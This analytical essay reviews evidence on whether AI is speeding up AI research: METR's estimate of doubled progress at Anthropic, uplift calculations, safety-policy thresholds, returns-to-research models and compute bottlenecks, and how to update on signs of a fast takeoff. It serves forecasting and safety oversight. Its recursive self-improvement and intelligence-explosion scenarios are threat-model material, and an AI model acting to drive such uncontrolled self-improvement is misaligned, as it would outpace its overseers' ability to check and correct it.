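A company can also raise its scores by training for the tests. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and it is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work. Earlier METR research, listed in its *Notes*, found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code it examined that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. A doubling on tests like these could therefore come with a smaller speed-up in useful work. Benchmark trends may also be biased towards straight lines, because benchmark designers react to the latest models and developers react to the latest benchmarks.

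Counting real discoveries would avoid the benchmarks. In a note for METR in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Such counts are a good check on whether AI's test scores reflect ability outside the tests. They are harder to use for measuring pace, because a model that improves steadily can produce a sudden burst of discoveries once it becomes good enough. OpenAI's October release would appear as a sudden jump on a chart of solved mathematics problems, even if the model behind it was exactly on trend.

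Public projects also make it easier to see who did the work. METR has separated the contributions of people and AI agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Outsiders can inspect each improvement in the speedrun and work out where it came from, but for work at Anthropic they have to rely on interviews that they can read only in part.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

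If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because researchers are only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, and only the methods have sped up. If methods supplied a share *s* of the earlier progress, they must now improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the total. That is 2.5 times as fast if *s* is two thirds, and 3 times if it is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
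2. Finding better methods takes labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the pace is proportional to √(labour × compute). Without extra compute, labour uplift has to be the square of the increase in pace, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, each further improvement takes more work, and Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

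She stresses that a tenfold uplift is like giving every researcher ten days of work time for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

Redwood Research uses nearly the same formula to estimate that an uplift of about 5 would double progress. It assumes that two thirds of progress comes from methods, and it gives labour slightly more weight than compute, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. Methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double, which requires an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3. Cotra's first two steps would give 6.25 if she also attributed two thirds of progress to methods. Most of the gap between 5 and 10 therefore comes from her third step, which Redwood Research leaves out because it is calculating the immediate effect of faster labour.

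The weight given to labour affects the answer more than this disagreement does. Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would change the answer to 3.7 and 21 respectively. The size of the speed-up matters just as much. The next table applies both formulas to different parts of METR's range, without Cotra's third step.

| Speed of progress | Basis | Uplift with Redwood Research's weights | Uplift with equal weights |
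|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Low end of METR's plausible range | 2.0× | 2.1× |
| 1.7× | AI's contribution, on METR's central guesses | 3.7× | 4.2× |
| 2× | METR's central estimate | 5.3× | 6.3× |
| 3× | High end of METR's plausible range | 12× | 16× |

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the estimates of Anthropic's staff. In informal emoji polls on Slack, respondents estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and people in its own trials had overestimated how much AI helped them. The agreement might also be a coincidence, because Cotra's calculated figure could vary widely.

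Other estimates of the actual uplift are lower. Redwood Research's post gave a guess of 1.55 in April, which by the same formula would have made progress just under 1.2 times as fast. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff add each day, and found that coding agents alone must have given researchers an uplift of more than 2. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful.

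METR's result is hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's own earlier figure, which implied that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40. If that were right, Anthropic's researchers would have to be working more than three times as fast as even they say they are. Either AI has contributed much less than METR thinks, or Anthropic overestimated the uplift needed for a doubling. The second seems more likely, since Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project had both estimated that a doubling requires much less uplift before METR's report came out.

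### Anthropic's doubling test

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the automation of AI research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

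Other companies use different tests. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, self-improvement reaches the "critical" level if a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also qualify. By Redwood Research's formula, a fivefold pace would require an uplift of about 34, so a company could pass Anthropic's test long before it was close to passing OpenAI's. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to progress substantially faster than historical rates but gives no number.

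The dispute over Anthropic's threshold began with its August Risk Report. In the public version, as Brinsa reports, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly be above 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

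In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and the next day Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that on 9 November Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

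Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since the policy covers what the company expects as well as what it observes. So Anthropic and Cotra now agree that the company has met its threshold, but they disagree about whether it had already done so with its existing models. The answer depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and it acknowledges that Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly before the break. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, a twofold speed-up by METR's measure would be about 1.7-fold by Anthropic's.

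## Returns to research, compute limits and whether gains compound

A company that has doubled its pace of progress may double it again, or may be back at its old pace in two years. The outcome depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up the company's research more than using up good ideas slows it down. Most forecasts of a software-only takeoff use some version of economists' standard model of this balance.

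### A model in which the product does the research

The economist Charles Jones built the model in 1995 to explain the growth of economies. In the AI version, *A* is the level of software, measured so that when *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The pace of progress is the percentage by which *A* grows each month.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of *A* then affects the pace in two ways:

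- The chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ. The exponent λ measures the returns to labour. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- The easier ideas are gone, which multiplies the pace by 2^(−β). The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Together these make the pace proportional to *A*^(λ − β). The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the pace by 1.52 because there is more labour and by 0.71 because new ideas are harder to find, so the pace rises by about 7%.

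The table keeps β at 0.5 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.0 months | 7.9 months | 11.2 months | 7.0 years |
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 5.0 years |
| 1.2 | 6.0 months | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 1.8 | 6.0 months | 2.0 months | 0.5 months | 1.9 years |

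In the same model, a speed-up fades unless the uplift from AI keeps growing. If AI tools give human researchers a fourfold uplift and then stop improving, the pace first rises 2.3-fold, with λ at 0.6. But because labour no longer grows, every further doubling of *A* cuts the pace by 29%, and the speed-up is gone after about two and a half doublings.

### What the limit means

When *r* is above 1, the model behaves like system B in the first section, whose ever-shorter rounds would all fit into 100 days. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.5 years if *r* is 1.2, or about 2 years if *r* is 1.8, and *A* would be infinite at the end of that time.

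No real system can keep accelerating forever. With *r* at 1.8, the thirtieth doubling would take less than an hour and a half, during which the AI systems would have to think of an improvement, test it and put it to use. Software can also get only so efficient on a given set of chips. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 for this reason, though nobody knows how much progress is possible first.

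Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI research is fully automated, which is 20 to 53 doublings. It equates this gain with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, when better software and more computing power have together increased effective training compute about tenfold a year.

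This comparison makes an *r* just above 1 look much less dramatic. In the example, the first 20 doublings would take six years at the recent rate, 5.6 years with *r* at 1.2, and about two years with *r* at 1.8.

A takeoff forecast depends as much on the starting pace as on *r*. If automation cut the first doubling from six months to one, every figure in the table would fall to a sixth. Twenty doublings would take 11 months with *r* at 1.2, and even with *r* at 0.8 the first ten would take only 14 months. A large enough initial jump could therefore bring years of progress very quickly, even if the pace then slowed.

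### Estimates of *r*

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, and compared the counts with existing estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

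The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade. These ranges don't account for most of the problems with the data. Papers on language models leave out relevant work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that the Transformer's "residual connections" drew heavily on. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that software progressed steadily.

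Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithms improved about threefold a year. Dividing the growth rate of algorithms by that of research effort gives an *r* just under 1. This method avoids counting papers but ignores everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly than its own staff. Including them would raise *r*.

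The two exponents are even less certain than their ratio, *r*. Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill regard this as unrealistic but hope that the errors in λ and β largely cancel in *r*. But the rate of acceleration also depends on the difference between the exponents. With the same *r* and a β of 0.5, the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated would take about 32 months instead of 17.

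### More researchers or better ones

Counting researchers is an odd way to measure an intelligence explosion because the count leaves out how capable each researcher is. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve very little.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI progress into two parts. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration needs both, and each has its own version of *r* that must be above 1.

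In this model, the tasks that still need people slow research less than one might expect, because people can move to them from automated tasks and because fast work on one task partly makes up for slow work on another. Given Tadepalli's figure for this substitution, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would allow nearly six times as much research, and on 90% of the tasks about 370 times as much.

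To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with data on how long different tasks take people. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Both are above 1 in 49% of his simulations.

That 49% depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, which nobody has measured well. Existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest progress and in none of the slowest fifth. Tadepalli also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments, so the true chance is lower if experiments are a bottleneck.

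### Whether labour can replace computing power

In a software-only takeoff, AI labour multiplies while experiment compute stays almost the same, but the estimates of *r* from paper counts come from years when both were growing. If research output depends on labour and compute in fixed proportions of one third and two thirds, Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding compute constant divides *r* by three. Their central estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and only the very top of the range for language models stays above 1.

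The weight given to labour determines this result. With Redwood Research's weight of 0.55, *r* for language models would be about 1.05. Using any fixed weight also assumes that extra labour keeps helping at the same rate however scarce compute becomes, which may be wrong.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested that assumption with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily a company replaces labour with compute, or compute with labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company uses σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, and an explosion needs only an *r* above 1. When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research however much labour is added, and an explosion can happen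 only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The next table shows how much research a company could do with more labour but the same compute, assuming labour and compute start out equally important.

| Labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 2.3× | 2.0× | 1.9× | 1× |
| 100 times as much | 35× | 10× | 6× | 1× |
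| Unlimited | No ceiling | No ceiling | 32× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu obtained two estimates of σ, at opposite ends of this table. Between 2014 and 2024, wages rose, computing power became much cheaper, and companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that researchers and computing power are good substitutes, with a σ of 2.58. But frontier models also became much larger. If a useful experiment has to be close to the size of a frontier model, the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for experiments. Under that assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

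Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the cost of compute differently, the first estimate fell below the threshold, from 2.58 to 0.89. The second estimate has a more basic problem, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, so the data can't be used to estimate the effect of changing that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make the result badly wrong.

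The disagreement is therefore about whether companies can learn what they need from experiments on small models. A company that can will be able to put millions of AI researchers to work on the chips it has. If methods must be tested near full size, most of those researchers will be waiting for results. More efficient algorithms wouldn't shorten the wait, because companies would use the savings to make frontier models more powerful, and a fair test would have to be scaled up to match.

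Researchers already predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu calculate that a company able to learn from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. That gain happens only once, so it would ease the compute bottleneck during a takeoff only if AI kept getting better at making such predictions, so that ever smaller experiments were enough.

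A ceiling could also be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case in the table's fourth column, a σ of 0.83, where unlimited AI labour makes software progress at most about 30 times faster. That rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but a year of progress would still take only about 12 days. The ceiling would be higher still for a company with plenty of chips but too few good researchers. Today's companies may be in that position, because compute has been growing faster than staff.

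### How long each round takes

A better model helps with research only after someone has trained it, but all these calculations treat research as a continuous flow in which every small gain contributes immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time* and shows that it affects which outcomes are possible.

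For *A* to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds have to finish before then. Ord proves that the gains must add up to an unlimited total and the time per round must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If the rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all finish within one year. If they take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, they also keep getting shorter, but the total time has no limit. A thousand rounds take about seven and a half years, and a million take more than fourteen.

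If rounds have a minimum length, bigger gains per round can't make *A* infinite in a finite time. Suppose that each round takes three months, the shortest possible, and that *A* grows 2-fold in the first round, 4-fold in the second, 8-fold in the third and 16-fold in the fourth. After a year *A* is 1,024 times higher. If this pattern continues, the doubling time of *A* approaches zero, but *A* is still finite at every later date.

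As that example shows, Ord's result is a weak argument against a fast takeoff. It rules out the infinite limit, which hardly anyone expected to reach, but still allows faster-than-exponential growth. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up, even without compounding, would bring a decade of progress every year. He thinks it plausible that automation would first accelerate growth by shortening each round to something like machine speed, and that growth would then continue at a steady, much faster rate until AI approached some limit.

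The shortest self-improvement loops may matter least. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds or minutes, but Ord expects the gains to run out if the underlying model stays the same. The self-improving programs built so far fit that expectation. Training a new model takes months but affects far more of what an AI can do. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A company that went from one generation every six months to one every six weeks would be removing one of the main obstacles to acceleration, whatever its benchmark scores.

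He doubts that anyone could recognise an explosion from a short stretch of data. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks explosive, but *A* would never become infinite if the pattern continued. A measured *r* above 1 is evidence for acceleration only over the measured range. The choice of measure can also mislead, because a time horizon could rise to infinity merely because a model had stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

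### What each index point has to contribute

Cunningham and colleagues propose a way for a company to check, between two releases, whether gains compound. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research, the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability, and the effect of greater capability on research effort.

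For the first, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. This implies a return of 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort needed to keep up the pace. For the second, they use Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To meet the condition, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, which is roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

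Nobody has measured the third number, which is how much research productivity rises with each point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit to research was close to zero, and Opus 4.8. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, it rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

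Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table keeps their other figures and replaces only that one.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9×, from Patel and Han | 0.6 | 26% |
| 3×, used by Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10×, Ho's best guess | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's figure, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But the 9% is probably too high, because it treats the staff's own estimate of their labour uplift as a gain in total research effort. If labour and compute matter equally, the gain is only about 4% per point, which would be too small in every row.

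An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but the latest gains would be 19% per point. The feedback could therefore have become self-sustaining without this being visible in the average. The most useful figure would be the productivity gain from the newest model compared with the one just before it.

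Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to check and then is held back by the rest. For example, if two stages of a training process each use half the computing power, an AI that eliminated the computation in one stage would make the whole process only twice as efficient. Similarly, code for graphics chips that already runs at 50% of the possible speed can become at most twice as fast. A spurt in AI research also wouldn't necessarily make AI much better at other work.

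Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This could keep self-improvement going where software progress alone would stall. Because this feedback is slower than software feedback, it matters more in a takeoff lasting years than in one lasting months.

### Experiments that could settle more of it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from historical data, and that experiments would now be more informative. They propose, for example, randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes. If groups with small budgets found nearly as many improvements that worked in large models as groups with large budgets did, compute would be less of a bottleneck than the pessimistic estimates suggest.

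Cunningham and colleagues would vary both labour and compute. Teams of people would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents as the labour. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be opinions, but managers make this kind of choice whenever they set a budget.

Another advantage of using agents is that a company can give a team 100 times as many of them, which it can't do with people. An increase that large makes it easier to tell values of σ apart. As the table of values for σ shows, four times the labour raises research output 2.0-fold if σ is 1 and 1.9-fold if it is 0.83. No realistic experiment could detect that difference, even though output has a ceiling only in the second case. With 100 times the labour, output rises 10-fold and 6-fold respectively. The company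 would have to allow for the possibility that the agents all try similar ideas, which would look like a shortage of compute.

A second kind of experiment would take improvements found on small models and test them at several larger sizes. If most of them held up, and newer AI systems were better than older ones at predicting which ones would, research could speed up a great deal on a fixed set of chips. Ho and Whitfill also want controlled tests of how much past progress came from better data. In Patel and Han's later test on small models, data accounted for the larger share of progress. Ho and Whitfill thought such a result could make an explosion less likely, but noted that AI might also learn to produce better data.

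One reader of their proposal doubted that these experiments were feasible and preferred to study what still prevents AI from doing the research, such as its need for so many examples and its difficulty learning on the job. Studying these obstacles would help show when full automation might arrive, but not whether progress would then speed up or fade.

Cost is the more serious obstacle. Testing whether a method works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford, and those companies would have to use scarce computing power on a question whose answer also helps their rivals. A single round of experiments would also provide little information about β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. To measure β, a company would have to repeat the experiment a year later with the same labour and compute, and see how much less progress it made.

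## What successful steps show about a fast takeoff

Until companies run experiments like these, outsiders have to judge the chance of a fast takeoff from the results companies choose to publish. Most of these are successes, such as a new model with higher scores or an agent that has improved its own code again. A success is evidence for a fast takeoff only if people who expect a fast takeoff had more reason to predict that success than people who expect gradual progress. If both groups thought the success equally likely, they should disagree as much afterwards as before.

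### How much one more improvement is worth

Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A new observation multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, the chance of seeing it if a fast takeoff is coming divided by the chance of seeing it if progress will be gradual. The chances in this table are invented.

| A company reports that | Chance if takeoff is fast | Chance if gradual | Likelihood ratio | New belief in a fast takeoff |
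|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its system improved again | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Equal improvements took less time, with more chips | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |
| Equal improvements took less time, with the same chips | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 50% |
| Equal improvements took as long as before, with the same chips | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 11% |

Another improvement barely changes the probability of a fast takeoff, because it was likely on both views. Five such reports in a row would raise that probability from 20% to about 25%. Even that overstates the change, because a system that has improved four times will probably improve a fifth time on either view.

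Shorter rounds on the same chips are much better evidence for a fast takeoff than one more improvement, which would surprise almost nobody. Compounding gains would shorten rounds, and the company can't have shortened these by buying hardware. Measuring the length of rounds could also have produced evidence against a fast takeoff, as the last row shows.

The 15% in the third row is debatable. Someone who expects gradual progress might say that a few rounds can easily get shorter before the gains run out, and so give this result a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5, and the belief would rise to 27%. Five rounds in a row, each shorter than the last, would be harder to explain this way.

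### Self-improvement without an explosion

One argument against a fast takeoff is that AI has been helping to build AI for years, and no intelligence explosion has followed. On the gradual view, AI contributes a little to its own development at first, then 60% of the improvements, then 90%, 98%, 99.5%, and finally all of them. The early part of that sequence has happened. The fast view allowed for the same events, but also for an explosion by now. Since the gradual view predicted only what happened, it should now seem somewhat more likely relative to the fast view.

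The logic is sound, but the lack of an intelligence explosion so far is only weak evidence against the fast view unless one was likely by now under that view. If the chance was 10%, the lack of an explosion would lower a 20% credence in the fast view to about 18%.

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI may not have reached the threshold yet. None of them predicted that modest gains in programmers' productivity would set off an explosion. This reply works well for the newer argument by Chan and colleagues, who expect AI's contribution to grow gradually before progress takes off. It works less well for Yudkowsky, who expected little gradual self-improvement before an explosion, so every year in which AI visibly speeds up research without exploding counts somewhat against him. His defenders can say that the two sides disagree about how sharply progress will accelerate, rather than how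 far it will get beforehand. This weakens the evidence against him but doesn't remove it.

Another reply is that the early parts of a fast and a gradual curve look alike. There is now enough data to test this a little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which climbs towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models caused it.

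*METR Time Horizons* gives a similar explanation for the rising length of tasks that models can complete. This length, called the time horizon, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer be scaled up so quickly.

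The reply therefore holds up, though for a slightly different reason. Gradualists such as Christiano also expect growth to accelerate, so an upward bend doesn't favor either view unless we know its cause. The explanation in *METR Time Horizons* can be tested because it gives a date. If spending on reinforcement learning has levelled off and time horizons are still growing tenfold a year, something else must be responsible, and AI's own work on its successors would be a leading candidate.

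### Signs named in advance

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, lists in advance what would change its author's mind, to avoid fitting results to an existing view afterwards. The list covers whether *r*, the returns to research effort, starts above 1, whether research needs a lot of compute, and whether good ideas will run out before AI is superintelligent.

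According to the post, strong evidence about the starting value of *r* would be progress that keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit, or a good randomised trial (or another study that separates labour from compute) showing that gains from labour compound. Medium evidence would be companies with less compute than their rivals continuing to make up for it with talent, as Anthropic has done. Large uplifts from coding agents are only weak evidence, because the author expects research taste to be the main constraint once coding is automated. Faster growth among start-ups is also weak evidence, since the wider economy affects it.

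If university groups with only a few chips, or Chinese companies cut off by export controls, continued to make large contributions to algorithms, that would be strong evidence that algorithmic progress does not require much compute. Methods developed in small experiments that then worked well in large ones would also be strong evidence. Mathematical theory that turned out to be useful for AI would be weaker evidence.

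The author expects only weak evidence about how long the ideas will last, because current progress reveals little about ideas that nobody has tried. A breakthrough in 2027 as large as the Transformer or GPT-3 would hint that big ideas still arrive at the old rate. Another hint would be a discovery in neuroscience that brains use a far more efficient learning method than today's models do.

The list is good, but it rates each sign mainly by how well it fits a fast takeoff, and a gradualist would have predicted some of the same signs. Hanson expects companies with less compute to keep up because useful ideas spread, so their success is weaker evidence than it first seems. The author also notes that a large company may have already made the same contribution as a small university group and kept it secret. Neither problem affects the randomised trial or acceleration after chip supplies stop growing.

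So far, only the weak sign has appeared. Coding agents appear to give large uplifts, but companies are still adding chips, so nobody can see how progress would go without the additional chips. The author expected some evidence within a year and fairly decisive evidence by 2030, but existing transparency laws don't require companies to publish most of that evidence.

#### Abilities that people could never scale up

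One commenter on the post doubts that most of this evidence matters. The commenter thinks a software-only takeoff depends on something that AI can accumulate quickly and people hardly can. This might be the ability to come up with good designs after far fewer experiments, or to invent new theory fast enough for AI to do in a few years what would take people a thousand. Records of human research would then be of little use, just as no one could have predicted how fast COVID-19 would spread by counting the years before it appeared.

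The author replies that the early part of a takeoff will probably look much like a very large amount of human labour, especially while people still manage it. If the returns to that labour are too low, a takeoff is less likely to start. The commenter answers that a later advance could still trigger one. Each new level of ability reached without a takeoff shows only that this level wasn't enough.

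The commenter is right that an *r* measured on human researchers can't rule out a takeoff driven by some new ability. By the same reasoning, a high *r* among human researchers can't do much to support such a takeoff, which weakens one of the main arguments for expecting a fast takeoff. Researchers could instead give successive models an unfamiliar problem and count how many experiments each needs to solve it. If the number fell quickly from one model to the next, the ability the commenter has in mind might be starting to grow.

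### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which their views differed, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the terms, from an exchange in November 2021. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at least once from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano later confirmed that he had lost.

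The result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, a likelihood ratio of 2. This equals the "1 bit of epistemic credit" that Christiano had said in advance it would earn Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, Yudkowsky would have lost only about an eighth of a bit, because both men thought that outcome likely.

Christiano had also said that if AI won a gold medal, he might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because the win would suggest to him that engineering effort mattered more than the smooth progress of scaling. But he planned a smaller change if AI won gold in only some years and still couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

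The bet's outcome shows that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would be good at contest mathematics. It is weak evidence about whether progress comes in jumps, since an AI had already reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, and it is no evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development. Christiano had warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving.

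Yudkowsky had named other events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, including a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world. Christiano didn't expect the first two either, at least before people had faced the risks of misaligned AI. The third would have been a much better test than the IMO, but nobody could expect to settle it for years.

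### Forecasts of the pace of AI research

AI 2027 gave dates for its milestones, so people can compare them with events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had already moved to 2028. Other team members had later medians, and the post suggests thinking of the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". If no intelligence explosion happened in 2027, that would therefore not refute the team's forecasts.

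AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By the summer of 2026, the estimate was 70–90%. Mowshowitz thinks events are ahead of the scenario because he looks at the speed-up in Anthropic's research rather than an average of many measures.

These comparisons show that the forecasters were roughly right about the early stages. They don't test the fast part of the scenario, which begins when AI takes over research and speeds up software progress by a factor of 25 or more. Progress could still accelerate explosively if research were automated three years late, and it could be slow even if automation came on time.

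#### Greenblatt's predictions for 2026

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts are more useful because he said beforehand how he would respond to different results. In late 2025 Anthropic expected "powerful AI", as capable as Nobel laureates in most fields, by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance. He then worked out what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was right, and compared that with his own forecast.

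| Date | Speed-up of research engineers if Anthropic was right | Greenblatt's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8× | |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | |
| September 2026 | About 5× | |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | 1.75× |

If progress by June matched the faster path, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to 15%. If progress over the year matched his own forecast, he would move his predicted dates slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should then admit it had been wrong.

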